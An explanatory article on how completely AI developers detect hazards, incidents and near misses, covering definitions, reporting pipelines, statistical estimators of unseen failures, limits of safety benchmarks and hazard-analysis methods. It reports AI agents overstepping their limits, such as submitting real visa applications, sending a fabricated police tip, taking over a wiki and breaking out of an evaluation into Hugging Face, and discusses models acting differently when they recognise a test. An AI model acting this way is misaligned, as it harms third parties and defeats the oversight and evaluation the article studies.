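# How completely AI developers find incidents, near misses and unknown hazards

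## Hazards, incidents, near misses and the meaning of completeness

AI developers learn from several sources what can go wrong with their systems. Engineers analyse a design before release, testers try to make the system fail, software scans the logs, employees raise concerns, and customers, researchers, journalists and affected companies report cases from outside. Each source reveals only some of the failures. Completeness is the share of all existing hazards, incidents and near misses that someone has found. The subject drew wide attention in 2026, after several developers disclosed that AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out its own steps, using tools such as a web browser) had acted outside their instructions. Some of these cases were months old before anyone outside the company heard of them.

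### One agent in three versions

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not it has yet done so. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or took an unauthorised or unsafe action. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by chance or because a safeguard prevented it.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* mentions a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place orders. Suppose such an agent compares prices for office chairs using an account that would also let it buy them, but it has never tried to buy any. The company has a hazard but no event. If the agent submits an order and the payment system rejects it because purchases need a manager's approval, the company has a near miss. If there is no such check and the order goes through, the company has an incident,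 even if it needs the chairs. The hazard is the same in all three cases, and it remains after the incident until somebody changes the agent or the account.

Official definitions differ from these. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reserves "incident" for events with actual harm and classes near misses as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built on media reports, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published their own definitions of two terms, described in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Their "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise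 the operator's policies, controls or security measures, with no mention of harm. Their "near miss" is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The rejected chair order is therefore a hazard for the OECD, plausibly an incident for the database and a near miss for the agencies. If a supplier's web page had contained hidden text telling the agent to buy, the agencies would treat the purchase as instructed, and it would fall outside their category.

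Whether an event counts as an incident depends on the definition used. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which a model that Anthropic was testing had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. This is an incident under the definition given above because the model did something unauthorised, but the OECD would class it as a hazard because it caused no harm. It is also unsettled whether the case is one incident or twenty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question how to count incidents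 when the same failure recurs or one model harms people in many separate deployments.

The choice of definition therefore partly determines how complete a record can be. A record that includes only realised harm can be complete by its own definition and still omit every rejected order, although rejected orders are evidence of the same hazard as completed ones and cause no harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses as a formal part of detection, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

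### Why a specification does not list the hazards

Engineers can use the specification for a piece of conventional equipment to work out many of the ways it might depart from what they intended. A language model has no such specification. Training adjusts a very large number of internal parameters until the outputs score well, and no engineer writes the rule that leads an agent to order chairs. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, attribute unintended and hazardous consequences to the complexity and inherent uncertainty of machine-learning components. They still want developers to do hazard analysis, and complain that few do.

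It is debatable how much of the difficulty comes from machine learning itself. *What's Really Different with AI?*, a 2025 paper on automated driving, discusses the engineer Koopman's remark that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The Vee is the standard sequence that runs from requirements down to code and back up through tests. In that sequence, careful engineering gives good grounds for expecting a system to be safe, and testing then confirms or refutes the expectation. Those grounds are weaker for a component trained on data. The paper accepts this but attributes a large part of the problem to the open world in which the vehicle drives, which would create uncertainty with any type of software. If that is right, a model whose inner workings were perfectly understood would still meet situations that no one had listed. The same applies to agents, because their input can be any text a user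 types or any page the agent opens.

The hazard may also lie outside the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, which are the mistakes closest to the event. In the chair example, the model's readiness to buy is a system factor, and the account that allowed too much is a contextual factor. Someone who inspected only one of them could judge it harmless.

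Further training can change a model's behaviour well beyond what the developer intended, so a list of the old version's hazards is evidence about the new version but not a guarantee. Even an unchanged version does not behave uniformly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, noted that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. They were concerned that investigators cannot easily reproduce an incident. The same variability makes one clean test run weak evidence that a failure cannot happen.

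### Three kinds of completeness

Nobody starts with a full list, so "complete" needs a definition. It can refer to the share of events found, the share of hazard types found, or the share of the probability of future failure that the known types account for. These shares can differ widely.

In an invented example, 90% of a customer-service chatbot's failures are miscalculated refunds. The other 10% are spread evenly over 1,000 rare kinds of failure, so each kind makes up 0.01% of the total. In a year with 1,000 failures, we would expect about 900 miscalculated refunds and about 100 rare failures, of some 95 different kinds because a few would recur. Three records of that year would score as follows.

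| What the record holds | Events found | Types found | Future failure probability from known types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure of the year | 100% | about 10% | about 91% |
| Half of the wrong refunds, all of the rest | 55% | about 10% | about 91% |
| Wrong refunds only | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |

A complete log of the company's events still leaves nine-tenths of the failure types unknown, and about one failure in eleven next year will be of a type the company has never seen. This fraction is called the missing mass, and statisticians can estimate it from the failures already observed. Deleting 450 wrong refunds would remove nearly half the events from the log but no types. An analyst who listed all 1,001 types before launch would have found no events, but would score 100% on both the share of types known and the share of next year's failures that are of a known type.

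The probability in the last column holds only for a particular usage distribution, the mix of inputs and situations the system gets in real use. If new customers make more unusual requests, and the rare kinds rise from a tenth to a fifth of all failures, the first record's 91% drops to about 82% even though the record hasn't changed. None of the three measures reflects severity, so the unknown 9% could include the most serious failure.

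The share of types is also a weak measure because it depends on how someone defines a type. With categories as broad as "wrong answer" and "wrong action", two entries would make the chatbot's record complete. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether any classification can cover everything and still be detailed enough to be informative. They note that a technology-based scheme from before the transformer (the design behind current language models) would now put most incidents under "other". The AI Incident Database had to deal with the difference between events and types early on, because its definition requires an event. McGregor and colleagues describe a backlog of "issues" that did not meet the criteria, including reports of risks that had not yet materialised.

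### Where events drop out

An event can get lost at several stages before it reaches an official record. The system has to log it, a person or program has to flag the log entry, and a person has to recognise the event as an incident and then report it outside the company. If the record takes only cases that developers are legally required to report, the event must also meet the legal threshold. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 incidents, each stage would have an invented pass rate, applied to the incidents that passed the previous stage.

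| Stage | Share that passes | Events left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Logged | 90% | 900 |
| Flagged | 50% | 450 |
| Recognised | 60% | 270 |
| Reported | 40% | 108 |
| Above the legal threshold | 20% | about 22 |

No single stage looks catastrophic, but the official record ends up with only about 2% of the events. The company knows of 270. Perfect logging would raise the final figure only from 22 to 24, while perfect flagging would double it to 43. A looser legal threshold that let through 40% would also double it, even though nobody would have discovered anything new. Working backwards from 22 cases to 1,000 requires the pass rates, and nobody has measured the whole chain for AI. The 22 are also unlikely to be typical of the 1,000, since dramatic events are more likely than dull ones to pass most stages.

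Logs determine the search frame, the set of records or situations that a search covers, and a search cannot find anything outside that frame. In a near miss, a rejected command may be the only trace of a blocked attempt. The US agencies ask developers in their guidance to keep rejected actions and tool calls as far as an investigation needs them, The National Law Review reports. A developer that stored only completed actions would have no record of the chair order.

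One figure for the flagging stage comes from an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, which Sidhu and colleagues cite. It found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents, so monitors alone would evidently have missed many. But the figure leaves out incidents that both people and monitors missed, so it is not a detection rate, the share of all real incidents in the searched material that a method finds. Incidents can also be flagged late. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of a security company, a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 went unnoticed for 72 days, so a count of incidents made that August would have left it out.

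An event can pass the first three stages and fail at the fourth. In spring 2026, agents of the developer OpenAI took over a dormant German wiki. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, drawing on Reuters reporting, says that OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The second reason makes some sense if the aim is to identify types of hazard, since a repeat adds no new type, but leaving repeats out of a count of events removes the cases that would show how common the behaviour is. In September, OpenAI introduced a procedure under which any employee may flag a case and investigators then assess, among other things, whether it should be published. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected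 AI model behaviour* gives target times of six business days for simple cases and twelve for those needing minor investigation, with no fixed timetable for complex ones. OpenAI said its first six reports were neither comprehensive nor evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

Even a famous incident can fall short of the legal threshold for reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Californian officials said that this did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organisation. Nearly everyone in the field has probably heard of it anyway, because events also reach the public by routes that the five-stage picture leaves out. GovAI lists independent researchers, the AI firms' own disclosures, breached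 companies and government evaluators as the ways people learned of recent cases.

### Counts without a denominator

Even if all the stages worked and a developer had a reliable count of incidents, it could not tell how often its system fails without a denominator, which is the number of runs, users or hours in which the failure could have occurred. Twenty-two incidents in a thousand runs call for a different response than twenty-two in a billion. As Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* points out, regulators can state car crashes per million miles driven, but for deepfakes even the right unit is unclear. It could be files generated, people exposed, or contexts in which a fake could do damage.

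Tests provide a denominator for calculating rates, but often for the wrong population. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 evaluation runs (about 8%), with 19 separate actions in total. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and Eurasia Review rightly warns against treating the result as a failure rate for products on sale.

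Rising counts are where the missing denominator does most damage. Reports of AI incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and by October 2025 that year's total had already passed the whole of 2024, Booth (2026) reported in TIME from the AI Incident Database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, break such a count down into three things that it mixes together. Written as a product:

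count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

If the number of reported harms rises by 50%, each use may have become 50% more dangerous. The same rise would occur if use doubled while harm per use fell by a quarter, which would mean the system had become safer. It would also occur if the system and its use stayed the same but the share of harms that people notice and report went from 10% to 15%.

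Mengesha and colleagues try to get around this by estimating harm and exposure separately and comparing two periods. They reason that a stable reporting bias matters less for a trend than for an absolute level, because a constant reporting share cancels out in the formula. They give no estimate when its plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. Their case study shows how rough the data are. They asked in how many conversations AI systems had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users who came to them for support. A program searching the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024, representing two harms, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms because some entries covered many people. The number of entries therefore grew sixfold while the number of harms grew at least five-thousandfold, and neither count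 measures how many such conversations took place.

The cancelling also fails when the reporting share changes, and it probably changed a good deal in the summer of 2026. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Those incidents had already happened, and the count rose because people had started to look for them. Counts for earlier years can change in the same way. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* that the AI Incident Database keeps revising its figures for those years.

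## Estimating the failures that have not been seen

Developers may not have found all the incidents that resemble the Hugging Face breach. Nobody can count the ones they missed, but the record of those they found gives some information about how many remain. Ecologists use similar records to estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of them, and software testers have borrowed their formulas. The main difficulty in applying these formulas to AI systems is that the systems violate several of their assumptions.

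### When nothing has gone wrong

Suppose a system fails with probability p every time it runs, and each run is independent of the others. The probability that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the probability that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, a tester can ask how high p could be before such a result would be a surprising piece of luck. If the tester draws the line at a 5% chance, the highest p that remains plausible is the solution of

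(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal JAMA.

The result is an upper bound, and the true failure rate may well be zero. If the rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would come up less than one time in twenty. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, since that chance would depend on how likely different rates were before the test.

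Thirty thousand runs without a failure only limit the failure rate to 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a product used 10 million times a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million runs without a failure.

The bound also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the detection rate is 50%, the tester sees failures at a rate of p/2, the bound on p doubles to 6/n, and the product could fail 2,000 times a day. Planting known faults is one way to measure the detection rate. Without such a measurement, a clean result is ambiguous. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which describes errors in the software that scores AI benchmarks, notes that the reported numbers look the same whether an audit found no problem or looked in the wrong place.

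### Very low failure rates

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants had to deal with this arithmetic long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They calculate that even if airliners met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

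Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing it would take to confirm a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once every 10 billion hours. On average, a single copy would run for over a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one failure. Even then, one failure would give the testers little evidence about the rate.

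When testers fix each bug as it appears, the frequent faults show up early, so the ones that remain are rare and removing each of them helps less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take 340,000 years to show up. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in a real command-and-control system, where the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Littlewood and Strigini also mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

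Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method existed for demonstrating such high reliability in complex software, even by combining different kinds of evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that this is difficult to do with probabilistic testing.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that can run much faster in tests than in use. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops to 1.3 years. AI agents may partly fall under this exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Checking the results is then a bigger obstacle than running the tests, and Butler and Finelli note that checking often takes longer than the run itself. Even a failure rate of one in a billion means about four failures a year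 at 10 million uses a day, and by the rule of three, a developer would need 3 billion runs without a failure to support a rate that low.

### Failures that turned up only once

The rule of three applies when testers have seen no failures. Usually they have seen some and want to know how many new types of failure are still to come. The Good-Turing method estimates this from the number of types seen exactly once, which statisticians write as f1. According to *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

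The reasoning is simple. Take n observations, set one aside and check whether its type occurs among the others. It will be missing from them only if that type occurred once in the whole set. A share f1/n of the observations would therefore have been new to someone who had seen all the rest, and this is a good guess at the chance that the next observation will be new too:

missing mass ≈ f1/n

Suppose that reviewers read 10,000 chatbot conversations and find 40 types of failure, 12 of them only once. The missing mass, the share of conversations that contain a failure of a type not on the list, is then about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. At 10 million conversations a day, that is about 12,000 conversations a day. If only 400 of the 10,000 conversations contained a failure, the same 12 cases imply that about 3% of failures are of unknown types. Both estimates are uncertain because 12 is a small count,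 and chance could easily have made it 8 or 16.

Estimating the number of unseen types takes one more figure: f2, the number of types that turned up exactly twice. Assume for a moment that all the rare types are equally common and each occurs λ times on average. The numbers of types with zero, one and two occurrences then stand in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, and f1²/(2f2) works out to exactly the number with zero occurrences. If some of the rare types are much rarer than others, more of them are missing than this. The formula, named after the statistician Anne Chao, therefore gives a lower bound:

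total types ≥ types seen + f1²/(2f2)

For the 10,000 conversations, 12²/(2 × 6) = 12, so there are at least 12 unseen types and at least 52 in total. The reviewers have found at most 77% of all types.

Both formulas give correct results for the invented customer-service chatbot with its 1,000 equally rare kinds of failure. In a year with 1,000 failures, about 90 of these kinds would occur once and between four and five would occur twice. From these counts, Good-Turing gives a missing mass of 9%, and Chao's formula gives about 905 unseen kinds.

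But suppose there are another million kinds that together cause one failure in a thousand. The year's log would gain about one entry. The Good-Turing estimate would correctly rise by a tenth of a percentage point, but Chao's figure would rise only to about 925, even though more than a million kinds are missing from the log. A log can therefore be used to estimate how often new kinds will appear, but it contains almost no information about how many there are. Chao's figure is also sensitive to chance when f2 is small. With 90 kinds seen once, it would be 1,350 if three kinds occurred twice and 675 if six did.

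### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches instead of from repeats within one. In an example from Geer's *The Undiscovered* (2015), a biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and releases them. A week later the biologist catches 62 frogs, six of them marked. If the marked frogs have mixed with the others, the marked share should be the same in the second catch as in the whole pond, so the pond holds about 41 × 62/6 ≈ 424 frogs. Geer recommends a slightly adjusted formula, which gives 377.

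Suppose two teams examine the same AI system separately. One finds 30 hazards and the other 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the hazards, then 24 is 40% of the total, which must be about 60. Together the teams have found 42 different hazards, so about 18 remain unfound.

The weak point is the assumption that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose that a system has 30 easy hazards, each of which a team finds 80% of the time, and 70 hard ones, which a team finds only 5% of the time. The average results for two independent teams would be:

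| | Easy | Hard | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that exist | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Found by each team | 24 | 3.5 | 27.5 |
| Found by both teams | 19.2 | 0.175 | 19.4 |
| Estimate from these averages | 30 | 70 | 39 |

The teams would find about 36 hazards between them and estimate the total at 39. They would think they had found over 90% of the hazards, when they had found only 36%. Almost all the overlap consists of easy hazards, so the calculation mostly measures how good the teams are at finding those.

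Geer describes a 1993 study in which Vander Wiel and Votta simulated this problem for reviews of software designs. They advised grouping faults that are about equally easy to find and making a separate estimate for each group. In the table, this gives the correct total of 100. But it works only if both teams find some of the same faults in every group. Here there is an 84% chance that the teams find none of the same hard-to-find hazards, and the formula then divides by zero.

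The estimate can also be too high if one team tests conversations and the other tests tool use, because they will find few of the same hazards. With two in common instead of 12, the estimate rises from 60 to 360. Shared training, checklists or attack software would make the estimate too low, because the teams would miss the same hazards. This is a particular worry when both teams use the same language model to generate their tests.

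Geer suggests at least three independent searches, and also discusses a second method, which estimates the total from how quickly the finds decline. If hunters remove 78 frogs in the first hunt and 57 in an equally long second one, the drop suggests that the pond started with about 290. If the catch does not drop, there may be too many frogs for the hunting to matter. Geer wants to use this method to learn whether security flaws are sparse or dense, because fixing one flaw out of six makes software noticeably safer, but fixing one out of 6,000 hardly does. A developer deciding whether to fix hazards one by one also needs to know whether they are sparse or dense.

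### Experience from software testing

Software testers have checked these formulas against large amounts of data. They use fuzzers, programs that run another program on millions of random inputs and detect crashes. Böhme treats each input as an animal and each path through the tested program's code as a species. If no input has caused a crash so far, all crashing inputs belong to undiscovered species, so the missing mass is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash. The bound applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Böhme compares this limitation to that of a net, which can't catch animals smaller than its mesh.

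His main example is a week-long run on libjpeg-turbo, a common library for handling images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them seen only once and 70 seen twice. The missing mass was about 7 in a million, and Chao's formula gave an estimated total of about 6,370 paths, of which the fuzzer had found 78%. After 24 hours, only 95 paths had been seen once, and the missing mass had fallen below one in a million. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and no crashes, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

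The estimate after 12 hours was therefore probably almost 1,000 paths too high, although it came from a formula for a lower bound. Chao's bound holds only on average, and it assumes that the chance of finding each species stays the same. This fuzzer kept changing those chances, because it keeps any input that reaches new code and generates variations of it.

Böhme also ran the fuzzer ten times on each of six programs for 100 hours. The average error of the estimated total fell to within 10% in the first 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for the other two. These figures understate the error, because Böhme measured it against the estimate at 100 hours rather than against a known total. For the program libxml2, the average estimate at 48 hours was about 9,900 paths, but the fuzzer found 10,846 when he let it continue for 800 hours. For another program, openssl, the estimated share of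 paths found fell from 93% to 89% between hours 48 and 100, although the fuzzer had found more paths in the meantime.

Lee and Böhme (2025) identified a different problem in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering. One run of a program can pass through hundreds of pieces of code. If each piece counts as a type, f1/n estimates the average number of new pieces per run instead of the chance of meeting anything new. In their illustration, the first run passes through 23 pieces, so Good-Turing gives a "probability" of 23. They correct this by counting the runs that contain at least one piece found in no other run, and dividing by n. The same correction would apply to AI logs in which one conversation can contain several failures. If the 12 single cases in the earlier example had occurred in only 8 conversations, the estimated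 missing mass would be 0.08% instead of 0.12%.

They tested both formulas on eight programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours per program, and compared the estimates with what an equal number of further inputs uncovered. The fuzzer did not adapt to its results in these tests. Good-Turing's average error was larger than the true value for seven of the eight programs, and 16 times the true value for one. The corrected formula's error was larger than the true value for three programs and was typically about a fifth of Good-Turing's. For the database program Sqlite3, the chance that an input would reach new code fell to one in a thousand after about 6 minutes. The corrected estimate reached that level after 7 minutes, and Good-Turing's after almost 6 hours.

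Overestimates waste computing time but don't create false confidence. They become enormous when the formulas are used to estimate the chance of a new bug, because most new code is harmless. For four programs with bugs, Good-Turing's error was 124 to 3,557 times the true probability, and the corrected formula's was 39 to 348 times. Both estimates can safely be used as upper limits on the chance of a new bug, but they are nearly useless for forecasting it.

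The errors were more dangerous when Lee and Böhme let the fuzzer adapt to what it found. One existing formula for this situation underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of at least 100 for all eight programs, so a tester who relied on it would stop far too early. Another overestimated that chance by a factor of 10 to 100 on average, even after Lee and Böhme's correction.

### How much a clean benchmark can change

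Kaur's preprint, published in July 2026, applies similar reasoning to AI safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. It asks how far one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, for example that a model gives harmful answers at a rate p or at half that rate. Kaur calls the largest possible shift within a feasible budget the evidential ceiling. If n prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

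[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

For a benchmark with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, and a rate p of 0.1%, this factor is 0.77. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test would now put the chance of the higher one at about 44%. If p is 1%, the same clean result would bring it down to about 7%. The number of clean prompts needed therefore depends heavily on how rare the harm is:

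| Higher rate p | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The last column would apply to a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent prompts is the most anyone can run. With that limit, a clean benchmark cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. A developer who could run and check ten times as many prompts could test for harms ten times as rare. For harms too rare to test this way, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging the benchmark.

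In the preprint, Kaur also defends benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. Kaur argues that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer whenever p is above 0.13%, and 1.4 times as strong at 1%. The comparison at 1% is less impressive than it sounds, because a single harmful answer also favours the lower rate. We would expect about five harmful answers at a rate of 1%, and between two and three at half that rate. Kaur's formulas show that the two results favour different rates only when p is below about 0.27%.

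Kaur then audits eight test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. If one model gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, the suites would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. A common standard is 80%, which would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to show that a single model's rate is below 1%. However, a model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59% of the time.

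This audit examines sample sizes more than the tests themselves. The calculation assumes the harm rates, and only the number of prompts differs between suites. Kaur acknowledges that one suite, XSTest, measures whether models refuse harmless requests and that another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. The conclusion that these suites are too small to detect rare harms still holds, because it follows from the number of prompts alone.

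### Independent draws

All of these calculations treat each test as independent, but AI test prompts often come in families, with one request reworded many times. A model that refuses the first version will probably refuse most of the others, so the later versions add less information. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Thirty thousand clean runs then count as about 8,800 independent ones, and the bound for the product with 10 million daily uses rises from 1,000 to 3,400 failures a day. Kaur describes the correction as approximate, but clustering always weakens the evidence from a clean result.

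Readers of published results can rarely make this correction. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials, and none that gave the correlation. An Anthropic model card from 2023 reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers collected five answers to each prompt, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is what users experience.

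The draws also have to come from the right population. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. On a text-similarity measure, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and only 0.06 against the real questions. This difference isn't necessarily a defect, since benchmark designers want to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users, and no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare the prompts with. But a test record without failures places no limit on failures in situations that the tests leave out. If no test covers half of a product's real use, the product could fail every time in that half and still have a perfect test record.

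### A stable system

The formulas apply to one system with one usage distribution, so strictly speaking, the count of runs without a failure goes back to zero whenever the developer changes the model. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about bug fixes, which can introduce new faults of any severity. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure. Further training of a language model raises the same problem.

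Evidence about the old version is still relevant, but the formulas don't show how much weight a developer should give it. Combining logs from several versions can also distort the Good-Turing estimate. A failure that occurred once in an old version and has since disappeared still counts towards f1, and a failure introduced in the new version may not have had time to appear. Changes in use cause similar problems, for example when a company gives an agent access to email for the first time.

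### Agreed types of failure

In fuzzing, software records which path each input takes, so people don't have to judge whether two inputs belong to the same species. With AI failures, reviewers have to decide which failures count as the same type, and their decisions can change the estimates even when the conversations are the same. In the example with 10,000 conversations, reviewers who merged the 12 types seen once into broader types already on the list would get a missing mass of zero. Reviewers who split each of the 6 types seen twice into two separate types would get 24 types seen once and none seen twice. The missing mass would double to 0.24%, and Chao's formula would divide by zero.

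Capture-recapture has the same problem when someone compares the teams' lists. If the teams describe hazards in different words and the person comparing the lists overlooks 4 of the 12 matches, the estimated total rises from 60 to 90. A developer should therefore decide on the categories before counting, and could ask two people to sort the failures separately to see how much the estimate changes.

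Böhme's model also requires that the same input always belongs to the same species. This does not hold for language models, but his framework can handle them by treating their random choices as part of the input.

### No adversary

Every estimate so far weights a failure by how often it occurs, which makes sense if users find failures by accident, but attackers look for them. A prompt that ordinary users would type once in 10 million conversations can become common within a day if someone publishes it. A low missing mass therefore gives no assurance against attacks, and neither do forecasts of rare model behaviour that assume ordinary use.

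Tests by skilled attackers need a different calculation. Kaur treats a whole attack campaign as one trial, because an expert bases each prompt on the previous answer, so a hundred prompts are not a hundred independent trials. The strength of the evidence from an unsuccessful campaign depends on how much more often such campaigns succeed against an unsafe model than against a safe one. If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, one unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the figures are 90% and 85%, it cuts the odds by only a third. To measure the success rate against an unsafe model, testers need to run the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe. Developers often build such models, Kaur writes, but almost never report the results.

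The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaur argues that if it then follows one strategy throughout the evaluation, the results can reveal only as much about its safety as that strategy allows, however many prompts the testers send. Thirty thousand runs without a failure could then provide little more evidence than a single observation of how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

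## Finding hazards by analysis before anything fails

The rule of three and the Good-Turing method need test runs or logs, which do not exist for a system that nobody has built yet. Engineers in the chemical, car and aircraft industries therefore also look for hazards by going through a design in a fixed order and asking at each point what could go wrong. They can find hazards this way that have never caused an event, but only in the parts of the system shown in their diagrams.

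### Three ways to search a design

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines one component, or one step of a process, at a time. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the version that hospitals use. People from several professions draw a flowchart of the process and list the ways each step can fail, with causes and effects. They score each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. They then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, which they use to decide which failures to deal with first.

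In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant line by line and uses guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to think of deviations from the intended design. For the flow in a pipe, the team would use "more" to ask what happens if too much liquid arrives. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, calls HAZOP probably the most widely used technique for identifying hazards in the process industry. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), written for hazardous industry, place the study at the detailed design stage. According to Rausand (2005), engineers developed the technique for chemical plants and later extended it to software.

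Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. Her central idea, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it, is that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, not with a broken component. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

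1. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, through which commands, and what feedback comes back.
3. For every command, they ask whether a hazard could arise if the controller fails to give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
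4. They look for reasons why a controller might act in one of these unsafe ways.

### A coding agent with a live database

Suppose an online shop uses an AI coding agent. A programmer describes a change, and the agent writes the code, tests it on a copy of the customer database and sends the programmer a summary. Once the programmer approves, the agent applies the change to the live database. The hazards below are invented examples of what each method could find.

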